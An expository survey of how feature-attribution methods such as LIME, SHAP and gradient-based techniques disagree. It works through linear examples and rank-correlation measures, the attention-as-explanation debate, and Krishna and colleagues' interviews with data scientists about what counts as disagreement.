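# Disagreement among feature-attribution methods: what counts as conflict and how it was first characterised

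## Feature attributions and the methods that produce them

Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, and two of them often produce different scores for the same prediction by the same model.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and an analyst wants to tell the applicant why. One attribution method ranks salary as the most important feature and credit score second. Another method, applied to the same model and application, reverses that order, so the bank has two candidates for the main reason. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which named the problem, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) report nearly the same case from a data scientist who often checked whether salary outweighed credit score in loan approvals.

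A black-box model is a trained model whose workings are hidden from the user or too complex to read directly, such as a neural network with millions of weights. A formula with five coefficients is not a black box, because anyone can read the coefficients. A post hoc explanation is computed after training, by probing the finished model. It is local if it concerns one prediction, such as a particular applicant's refusal, and global if it summarises how the model treats applicants in general. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters a great deal across all cases may not matter in a particular one, and vice versa.

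All the methods below are local, meaning they explain the model's output for one input at a time. The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns one number, such as a credit score or the probability of a class. A feature attribution for $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature. The size of $\phi_i$ represents the strength of feature $i$'s contribution, and its sign represents the direction. The features are usually the columns in a table of loan data, the words in a text, and the pixels or patches of pixels in an image.

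A feature's contribution is measured relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to the way people ordinarily assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so a substitute value has to represent its absence. For images, the usual choice is a black picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list all zeros, the average of the data, random draws from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. Masking is the closely related rule for replacing a feature's value when a method treats that feature as absent.

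Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can still look sensible. For example, a heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph will seem right to most viewers, even if the network relied on the lawn. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows the true contributions in a real black box, so when two methods differ, there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty model, or from side effects of altering the data.

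### Six methods

Six methods appear often in comparisons. LIME and KernelSHAP are perturbation-based, meaning they feed altered copies of the input to the model and measure how the output changes. Vanilla Gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are gradient-based, meaning they use the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It fits a simple model $g$ to the black box in the neighbourhood of one input, by minimising

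$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which parts of $x$ the copy keeps. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises the complexity of $g$. The method deletes random words from a text or greys out random patches of an image, and collects the black box's prediction for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights, which are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed only at local faithfulness, and they concede that if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

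KernelSHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It estimates Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

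where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds on joining $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the feature's average addition over every order of arrival.

Computing this exactly takes $2^d$ values of $v$, which is already more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP reaches the same numbers by a regression much like LIME's, on rows of ones and zeros, but with no complexity penalty and with the weight

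$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features left on. With four features, a row with one or three of them on gets weight 1/4 and a row with two gets 1/8. The heavy weights therefore sit at both ends, on nearly empty and nearly complete inputs, whereas LIME's sit only near the complete one. Rows with everything on or everything off get infinite weight, and this forces the attributions to add up exactly to the prediction minus the average prediction. In practice the software samples some of the rows, and the result is an estimate.

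Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature whose effect grows must not lose credit. The attributions are unique only for a given definition of "missing". KernelSHAP normally replaces missing features with values from reference data, treating the features as independent of one another.

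Vanilla Gradient is just the derivative:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The derivative of the output with respect to feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes as the feature moves a tiny distance from its present value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear image classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows the pixel's importance. They then used the derivative to form the closest linear approximation to a deep network around one image. Their maps kept only the derivative's absolute value, which omits the direction of the effect, so comparing signs between methods requires the signed derivative.

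Gradient times Input multiplies that derivative by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Zero is thus the baseline, whether or not the user chose it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is encoded as 0, the product will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball, because the gradient at each of the ball's pixels is multiplied by zero.

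Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the baseline $x'$ explicit and averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients averages gradients because a function may be flat at the input but steep on the way there. Their example has one feature and an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input both give the feature an attribution of 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it 1, the whole change in output. In general, its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and computing them takes about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

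The baseline still matters a good deal. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but gives it all to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1, 0)$, because only $x_2$ differs from that baseline.

SmoothGrad averages Vanilla Gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

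$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues wanted cleaner pictures. Judging by eye, again for lack of any ground truth, they found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little. Two versions of the SmoothGrad formula are in use. The original averages signed derivatives, while Sarpong and Commey print it with absolute values. The signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the absolute version is not the gradient of any function. Two programs called SmoothGrad can therefore return different numbers, and comparing signs makes no sense with the absolute version.

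SmoothGrad also alters the input, but it belongs with the gradient-based methods because it averages gradients, not outputs. In practice, the two families differ in the access to the model they require. LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's predictions on chosen inputs, so they work on decision trees as well as neural networks. Gradient-based methods need a model with useful, accessible derivatives, but they are usually much faster. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention perturbation methods that take up to hours for a single image, compared with one or a few passes through the network for methods that propagate backwards.

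### One linear model, three attributions

The methods can part company even on a model that anyone can check by hand. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and read it as a credit score, in which $x_1$ is income as a multiple of the average applicant's and $x_2$ is years in the current job. An applicant with a tenth of the average income and four years in the job, $x = (0.1, 4)$, scores $0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3$. The average applicant, at $(1, 3.9)$, scores 4.95.

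The gradient is $(3, 0.5)$, the two coefficients. Multiplying it by the input gives $(0.3, 2.0)$. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same pair, because the gradient of a linear function is constant. For Shapley values with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the formula $w_j(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. That comes to $3 \times (0.1 - 1) = -2.7$ for income and $0.5 \times (4 - 3.9) = 0.05$ for years in the job. The sum is $-2.65$, which equals $2.3 - 4.95$.

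| Method and setting | Income | Years in job | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 0.5 | Income |
| Gradient times Input; Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.3 | 2.0 | Years in job |
| KernelSHAP with independent features and means (1, 3.9) | −2.7 | 0.05 | Income |

The top feature changes between the rows, and income changes sign, but every number is exact and correctly describes the model. One more unit of income would raise the score by 3, income supplied 0.3 of this applicant's 2.3 points, and the applicant's low income makes the score 2.7 points lower than it would be with an average income. "Income: +3" and "income: −2.7" are therefore both true, though somebody who heard only those two values would think they contradicted each other.

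LIME is missing from the table because its place depends on the settings. If switching a feature off means replacing it with zero, the fitted weights are $(0.3, 2.0)$. If the user instead changes the raw values slightly and fits the line to the changed values, the weights are $(3, 0.5)$. So the division into perturbation-based and gradient-based methods does not predict which methods agree here. Most of the disagreement comes from the baseline. When Integrated Gradients uses the averages $(1, 3.9)$ as its baseline instead of zero, it also returns $(-2.7, 0.05)$.

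Methods that use the same baseline can still disagree when the model is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither raises the output without the other. Although Sundararajan and colleagues invented Integrated Gradients, they call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

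*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) accepts both of the first two rows, the bare coefficient and the coefficient times the input, as natural explanations of a linear model. Ancona and colleagues show that the two have different uses, with a model of total capital after ten years, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for money put into two investments. The coefficients show that the next unit of money would add more in the second investment. But for someone who put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final capital and the second only 10,000. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that the two kinds of explanation capture different aspects of a model and need to be compared separately.

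Papers use the terms "local" and "global" inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call the bare gradient a "local" attribution and the gradient multiplied by the input a "global" one, although both explain a single prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* reverses the two terms. Below, "local" has its usual meaning of "about one prediction".

### Rank correlation

The numbers in the table are in different units, so subtracting one row from another would mean little. Researchers therefore often compare only the order in which two methods rank the features. The standard measure is rank correlation, which ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Krishna and colleagues use Spearman's version, and Kendall's is also common.

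Spearman's coefficient depends on how far each item moves. With no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs. It is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.

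Suppose method A ranks salary first, credit score second and loan amount third, while method B ranks credit score first, salary second and loan amount third. Two features differ by one place, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one flips, so Kendall's coefficient is $(2-1)/3$, about 0.33. Suppose method C ranks credit score first, loan amount second and salary last. Compared with A, salary drops two places and the other features each rise one, so Spearman's coefficient falls to −0.5 and Kendall's to about −0.33.

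Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients score the same pair of lists differently, so figures from studies that use different coefficients are not directly comparable. Short lists also allow only a few possible scores. With three features, Spearman's coefficient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two random orders are identical one time in six. Both coefficients count a swap between first and second place as much as a swap between the last two, though the user of an explanation may never read that far down.

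Features can be ranked by size or by signed value, a choice that is easy to overlook. In the linear example, Vanilla Gradient gives $(3, 0.5)$ and KernelSHAP gives $(-2.7, 0.05)$. Income ranks first in both by size, so the correlation is 1. If the ranking uses signed values, income is first for Vanilla Gradient but last for KernelSHAP, and the correlation is −1.

### Disagreement, instability and differences between models

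Disagreement here means a difference between the attributions that two methods give for the same prediction of the same model. Attributions can also differ for reasons other than the choice of method.

Attributions can differ because the models differ. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and got quite different lists of words for the same document. One of the classifiers was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but the words behind its prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. LIME produced both lists, and the difference between them is useful information about the classifiers.

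Instability is a change in one method's own output when the input, the random seed or the settings change slightly. Smilkov and colleagues picked one pixel and gradually changed the whole image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives at that pixel varied widely. LIME has an additional source of instability, because each run draws its own random sample of altered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust" to this, since distant samples get low weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of uncertainty in LIME, warned against overlooking the uncertainty introduced when LIME fits its explanation.

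Instability within a method is easy to mistake for disagreement between methods, because an unstable method's results will differ from those of every other method and from its own across runs. Sarpong and Commey advise checking each method against a run of the same method with more computation before reporting that two methods disagree. Repeating runs also helps. If two runs of LIME with different seeds have a rank correlation of 0.6 with each other, then a correlation of 0.6 between LIME and KernelSHAP is not by itself evidence that the methods differ by more than LIME's own noise.

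## Agreement as a test of explanations, 2019 to 2021

Before the disagreement problem had a name, researchers measured disagreement mostly to test an explanation they doubted. They counted it in the explanation's favour if it ranked the features much as established methods did, and against it otherwise. The practice grew out of a dispute about attention, a component of many neural networks that process language.

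### Attention weights against other scores

A network with attention turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Many researchers displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and read the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction. Attention weights differ from post hoc attributions because the network computes them while making its prediction, and they are never negative. But each word has a weight, so the words can be ranked by attention and the ranking compared with one from an attribution method.

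Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both mainly on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital notes, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

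For the first expectation, they compared the attention weights with two scores. The first was the gradient, the size of the output's derivative with respect to each word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. Across datasets and classes, the mean Kendall correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. On IMDb, a collection of long film reviews, the correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.37, which means the two rankings put roughly two in three pairs of words in the same order, compared with one in two expected for unrelated rankings.

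Statistical significance was a poor guide to the strength of these correlations. On IMDb, where the mean correlation was 0.37, the correlation was significant for nearly every review. On the single sentences of SST, another film-review dataset, the mean was slightly higher, at about 0.4, but the correlation was significant for fewer than 60 per cent of sentences. The IMDb reviews average 179 words and the SST sentences 19, and even a weak correlation becomes significant in a long enough list.

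Two further comparisons make the result less likely to be noise. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated better with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on one dataset. And when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states explained the weaker correlation, because each state can carry information from the whole text. A large weight at the position of "waste" is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the word "waste".

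To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained network and left everything else alone. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest for "waste". They found other weights that were highest for "was" and produced the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. They wrote that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible", and concluded from the two sets of experiments that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

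Weak correlation shows that an explanation is bad only if the gradient and leave-one-out scores are close to right and only one ranking can be right. Jain and Wallace did not fully commit to either assumption. They said they did not mean to treat these scores as ground truth, and they called the required strength of correlation "an admittedly subjective question". They also allowed that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, in which case they thought the model should highlight all of them.

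Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticised the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for new weights separately for each text, with far fewer constraints. With 179 words to combine into one number, it is no surprise that many combinations give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another set of weights does not make the first set wrong, since attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

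Their own experiments partly supported attention. They first made all the weights equal to test whether the network needed attention. On a task that separates baseball from hockey posts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations on this dataset, so the weights there may have had little to explain. On the diabetes notes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

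Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained whole networks to imitate the original network's predictions while using different attention weights. They found such networks, which supported Jain and Wallace, but the new weights were less useful for guiding another network. On IMDb, a simpler network that processed each word without its context scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating network's weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter, but this does not show that they faithfully describe how the original network used those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter advised caution to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

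### Holding the other methods to the same standard

The reply did not refute the correlation test, and several later papers presented a higher correlation with some attribution method as evidence that a modified form of attention was easier to interpret. This practice, which came to be called "agreement as evaluation", assumes that the established attribution methods agree with one another. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do.

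Neely and colleagues compared attention with five attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on the actual input with its activity on a baseline input, and passes the differences back to the features. Grad-SHAP adapts Integrated Gradients to estimate Shapley values, and Deep-SHAP adapts DeepLIFT to do the same. Where a method needed a baseline, they used the padding token, a meaningless filler that makes texts equally long.

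They trained two kinds of network, the BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace and DistilBERT, on five datasets, three times each with different random seeds. DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, applies attention in successive layers, so they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all the layers, to get one weight per word. In two datasets, IMDb and SST-2, the network judges whether a film review is positive. The other three contain pairs of texts. In MNLI and SNLI the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora whether two questions are duplicates. They drew 500 examples from each test set and computed Kendall's coefficient over the full ranking of the words.

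The mean correlation among the attribution methods was 0.27 overall, 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages leave out the comparisons of Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and of DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because a method and its SHAP variant share most of their computation. Including them would raise the means to about 0.50 for the BiLSTM and 0.19 for DistilBERT.

The pairwise values appear in full in a follow-up by Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. Averaged by dataset, they come to:

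| Dataset | BiLSTM: attribution methods with each other | BiLSTM: attention with attribution methods | DistilBERT: attribution methods with each other | DistilBERT: attention with attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
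| All five | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The pattern that Jain and Wallace reported holds for the BiLSTM on film reviews. The attribution methods agree fairly closely with each other, and attention agrees less closely with them. For DistilBERT the test fails, because attention correlates with the attribution methods slightly better than they correlate with one another. Anyone who rejects attention for its low agreement would have to reject the other five methods too.

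Some of the disagreement came from the way Neely and colleagues ran LIME. An earlier version of *Order in the Court* reports lower mean correlations than the 2022 paper (0.22 overall, 0.35 for the BiLSTM and 0.09 for DistilBERT). It averages fewer pairs of methods, and it gave LIME only 250 altered copies of each text, while the 2022 paper used 1,000 copies and different software. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.25 in the earlier version and 0.65 in the 2022 paper, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.73 in both. So a large part of the apparent conflict between LIME and Integrated Gradients on these reviews came from LIME's settings. On SST-2, however, the correlation between the two methods fell from 0.62 to 0.50 despite the extra copies.

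### Does low agreement show that a method is bad?

Neely and colleagues argued that low agreement between methods does not show that any of them is unfaithful. If there were one ideal ranking of the words, and methods were judged by their correlation with it, then at most one of several barely correlated methods could be good. But there may be no such ranking. A network's decision is complicated, a ranking of words captures only a small part of it, and different algorithms may compress it in different but equally valid ways. In that case the methods can all be faithful and still disagree, so low agreement is not evidence against any of them.

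In the credit-score example, Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input rank the two features in opposite orders, a Kendall correlation of −1, yet both attributions are exact. An agreement test would reject one of these correct attributions, so it does not test correctness.

That example shows only that faithful methods can disagree. The methods in *Order in the Court* may not all have been faithful, and Neely and colleagues did not measure whether they were. One of their results is hard to explain by the existence of many valid rankings. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, and each word has only one Shapley value for a fixed definition of a missing word. Yet on DistilBERT, the mean correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.04 on SST-2 to 0.18 on MNLI. Unless the two programs handled missing words differently, at least one of them must have approximated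 Shapley values poorly. The 2022 paper calls the result surprising but does not draw this conclusion.

Neely and colleagues thought it unlikely that largely unrelated algorithms would converge on the same wrong ranking, so high agreement on the simpler tasks might be a good sign. They also noted that if faithful rankings are common, high agreement is also uninformative. The first point seems sound for unrelated algorithms, but four of their five methods are closely related, and methods that share a baseline can share its faults. LIME's agreement with the others is somewhat better evidence because LIME uses no gradients. In the 2022 paper, it correlated with Integrated Gradients at 0.50 and 0.65 on the film reviews with the BiLSTM. That is a reason to take the attribution methods seriously there, but not quite a reason to call attention wrong, since attention weights show how the network mixes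 its hidden states, not how a word affects the output.

### The 2022 follow-up and the trouble with full rankings

In 2021 Neely and colleagues called rank correlation largely uninformative about the quality of attribution methods in general, but still advised practitioners to check the agreement of as many methods as possible. The 2022 follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, made a narrower claim, that the field should stop using agreement to evaluate attention. It took no side on whether attention is an explanation, and advised people to try several methods and judge whether the results fit human intuition for the use at hand. By then Krishna and colleagues had interviewed data scientists about disagreement, and the follow-up cites their measurements as support.

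Human intuition is a doubtful replacement for agreement, because it measures how sensible an explanation looks rather than how faithful it is. Neely and colleagues suggested combining human judgement with other diagnostic tests, which would help only if some of those tests measure faithfulness.

The follow-up also objected to the measure itself. In one sentence from SST-2, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically" and the heatmaps looked much alike, but the average Kendall correlation between them was 0.01. Kendall's coefficient counts every pair of words equally, though most words in a text matter little to the prediction. If two explanations of a 179-word review rank the same ten words at the top in the same order, a reader who looks only at those words will see no disagreement. But if the other 169 words are ranked at random, the correlation will average only 0.11, the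 same as the mean for DistilBERT.

Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this. They conceded that unimportant words could lower the coefficient, but replied that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which stayed higher. Their reply supports the comparison between methods, but it does not make 0.11 a good estimate of how much two explanations differ in the words that people read.

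Other measures can instead overstate agreement. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention with gradient-based importance scores on 10,000 images. For most images, the Kendall correlation was about 0.05, but the cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of scores as arrows and measures the angle between them, was above 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is compatible with almost no agreement. Two long, unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75 because all the numbers are positive.

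### Counting shared features

A simple way to ignore unimportant words is to compare only the top-k features, those with the largest attributions regardless of sign. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) did this for text classifiers, comparing LIME, SHAP and each model's built-in scores, such as attention weights or linear-model coefficients. It measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. Two top-ten lists with five words in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

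Lai and colleagues expected the methods to agree most about the very top words but found no consistent tendency. Similarity rose with k on one dataset, stayed level or rose on another, and varied on the third. The unimportant words therefore cannot fully explain the low correlations. They also expected LIME to be closer to SHAP than to the built-in scores, since LIME and SHAP both build an explanation by adding up contributions, but it was not reliably closer. Agreement between methods was generally lowest on the neural networks, as it later was on DistilBERT, though most pairs of methods still overlapped more than random lists would. Lai and colleagues described these differences but did not use them to declare any method invalid.

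*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) ran six methods on four systems that detect malware or find flaws in program code. It computed the share of the top ten features (the top 50 for one system with very long inputs) that each pair of methods had in common. For the system that finds flaws in code, all the methods picked different top-ten features. In one program with a buffer overflow, Integrated Gradients highlighted a call to the function wmemset, while LIME highlighted a call to memmove and marked wmemset as evidence against a flaw.

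Because the explanations overlapped little, this study also used a separate test, which removed each method's top features and recorded how quickly the model's score for its original prediction fell. On an Android malware detector, Integrated Gradients did best with an area under the curve of 0.446, against 0.580 for LIME and 0.891 for SHAP (lower is better). This test checks an explanation against the model instead of against another explanation, but it also depends on a baseline. Removing a feature from that detector meant setting it to zero, which favours methods that also treat zero as absence.

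In software engineering, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, studied models that predict which files in a program contain bugs. The features were measurements of the code and its history, such as the number of changes to a file. The explanations came from LIME and from BreakDown, which adds features one after another and records how each shifts the prediction. Shin and colleagues used two measures on the top ten features:

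- *hit_rate* is the share of the ten features that appear in both explanations, from 0 to 1.
- *rank_diff* is the average number of places by which a feature moves between the two lists. A feature missing from the other list counts as a move of 10, so the measure runs from 0 for identical lists to 10 for lists with nothing in common.

In the study's opening example, a logistic regression and a decision tree both flagged the same file as buggy, but LIME's explanations of the two predictions shared only two of ten features, a hit_rate of 0.2. The study then compared logistic regression with five other classifiers across 32 releases of nine Java projects, using only files that both models predicted to be buggy. LIME had an average hit_rate of 0.56 and an average rank_diff of 5.7, while BreakDown averaged 0.64 and 4.8.

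The hit_rate and rank_diff measures overlap heavily. LIME's hit_rate is 0.56, and the missing features alone contribute about 4.4 of its rank_diff of 5.7. The features that appeared in both lists moved only two or three places on average.

Hit_rate also needs to be compared with chance. After Shin and colleagues removed irrelevant and closely correlated features, each model used between 22 and 27, so two random lists of ten would share about 40 per cent of their features. In a related experiment with rebalanced training data, LIME's hit_rate rose from 0.52 for the top five features to 0.71 for the top fifteen. Random lists would score about 0.2 and 0.6, so chance alone would produce a larger rise.

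Shin and colleagues concluded that LIME and BreakDown are unreliable for defect prediction, but their results do not quite support that, because each comparison applied one method to two different models. They said they were comparing each technique with itself, not with the other. A logistic regression and a decision tree can flag the same file for different reasons, and a faithful method should then give different explanations, as LIME did for the two newsgroup classifiers. A hit_rate of 0.56 reflects both real differences between the models and any error in the explanations, and the study could not separate the two.

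## What data scientists called disagreement in 2022

In the studies of attention, malware detection and defect prediction, the researchers decided for themselves how to measure agreement. Krishna and colleagues began by asking people who use attribution methods at work what they would call a disagreement. They turned the answers into measures, then ran a second study online to see what people do when two explanations disagree. They released a preprint in February 2022 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. The two versions differ in a few details that affect how far the results can be trusted.

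### The interviews

Krishna and colleagues held half-hour, semi-structured interviews with 25 data scientists. In the journal version they say they recruited people by email at three firms in the United States, while in the preprint they mention only "various companies" in technology and financial services. All the interviewees used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work, to understand models and to explain them to customers and managers. Sixteen had more than two years' experience with such methods, and nine had 8 to 12 months. Nineteen were men and six were women.

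The paper prints three of the questions:

- How often do you use several explanation methods to understand the same prediction?
- What constitutes disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction?
- How often do you encounter disagreement between different methods' explanations of the same prediction?

Twenty-two of the 25 data scientists (88 per cent) said they almost always use several methods. Twenty-one (84 per cent) said they had often run into some form of disagreement.

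The 84 per cent is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how often two methods disagree about a prediction. It also mixes different ideas of disagreement, because each interviewee answered according to their own. Someone who expects two methods to rank the top ten features identically will see disagreement nearly all the time, since ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and will see it more often than someone who worries only when the methods give a feature opposite signs.

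### Four criteria

The interviewees usually looked at the top 5 to 10 features of an explanation. Krishna and colleagues sorted what they said about disagreement into four criteria:

| Two explanations disagree if they differ in | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| which features are at the top | 21 of 25 | 84% |
| the sign of the top features | 19 of 25 | 76% |
| the order of the top features | 18 of 25 | 72% |
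| the relative order of certain features of interest | 16 of 25 | 64% |

To illustrate the criteria, suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan, and a positive number means the feature pushed towards refusal.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| Salary | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Past bankruptcies | 0.20 | −1.5 |
| Loan amount | −0.10 | 1.2 |
| Years in job | 0.05 | 0.3 |

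Ranked by the size of their attributions, the top three features for method A are credit score, salary and past bankruptcies. For method B they are credit score, past bankruptcies and loan amount. The sets differ because B has loan amount in place of salary. The order also differs, with past bankruptcies third for A and second for B. The sign of the attribution for past bankruptcies differs between the methods as well.

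Whether the methods disagree on the last criterion depends on which features the user cares about. The data scientist who compared salary with credit score would find no disagreement here, because both methods rank credit score higher, but a colleague who compared salary with past bankruptcies would find one. The features of interest can also rank so low that someone reading only the top three would miss them.

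The shares in the first table are easy to over-interpret because they come from only 25 people. Sign and order differ by one person, and the most and least common criteria differ by five. If the 25 were a random sample of data scientists, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 65 to 94 per cent for the top features and about 45 to 80 per cent for the features of interest. The four counts add up to 74, so interviewees mentioned about three of the four criteria on average, and possibly none of them mentioned all four.

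The counts also show what interviewees said they rely on, which is slightly different from what they would call a disagreement. Twenty-one people described the set of top features as the most critical information they rely on, and 18 said that they consider the order of those features very carefully. Krishna and colleagues conclude from this that the interviewees would call a difference in the set or the order a disagreement. That inference is reasonable, since people notice changes in the things they read, but a data scientist could consider the order carefully and still not mind when the fourth and fifth features swap places.

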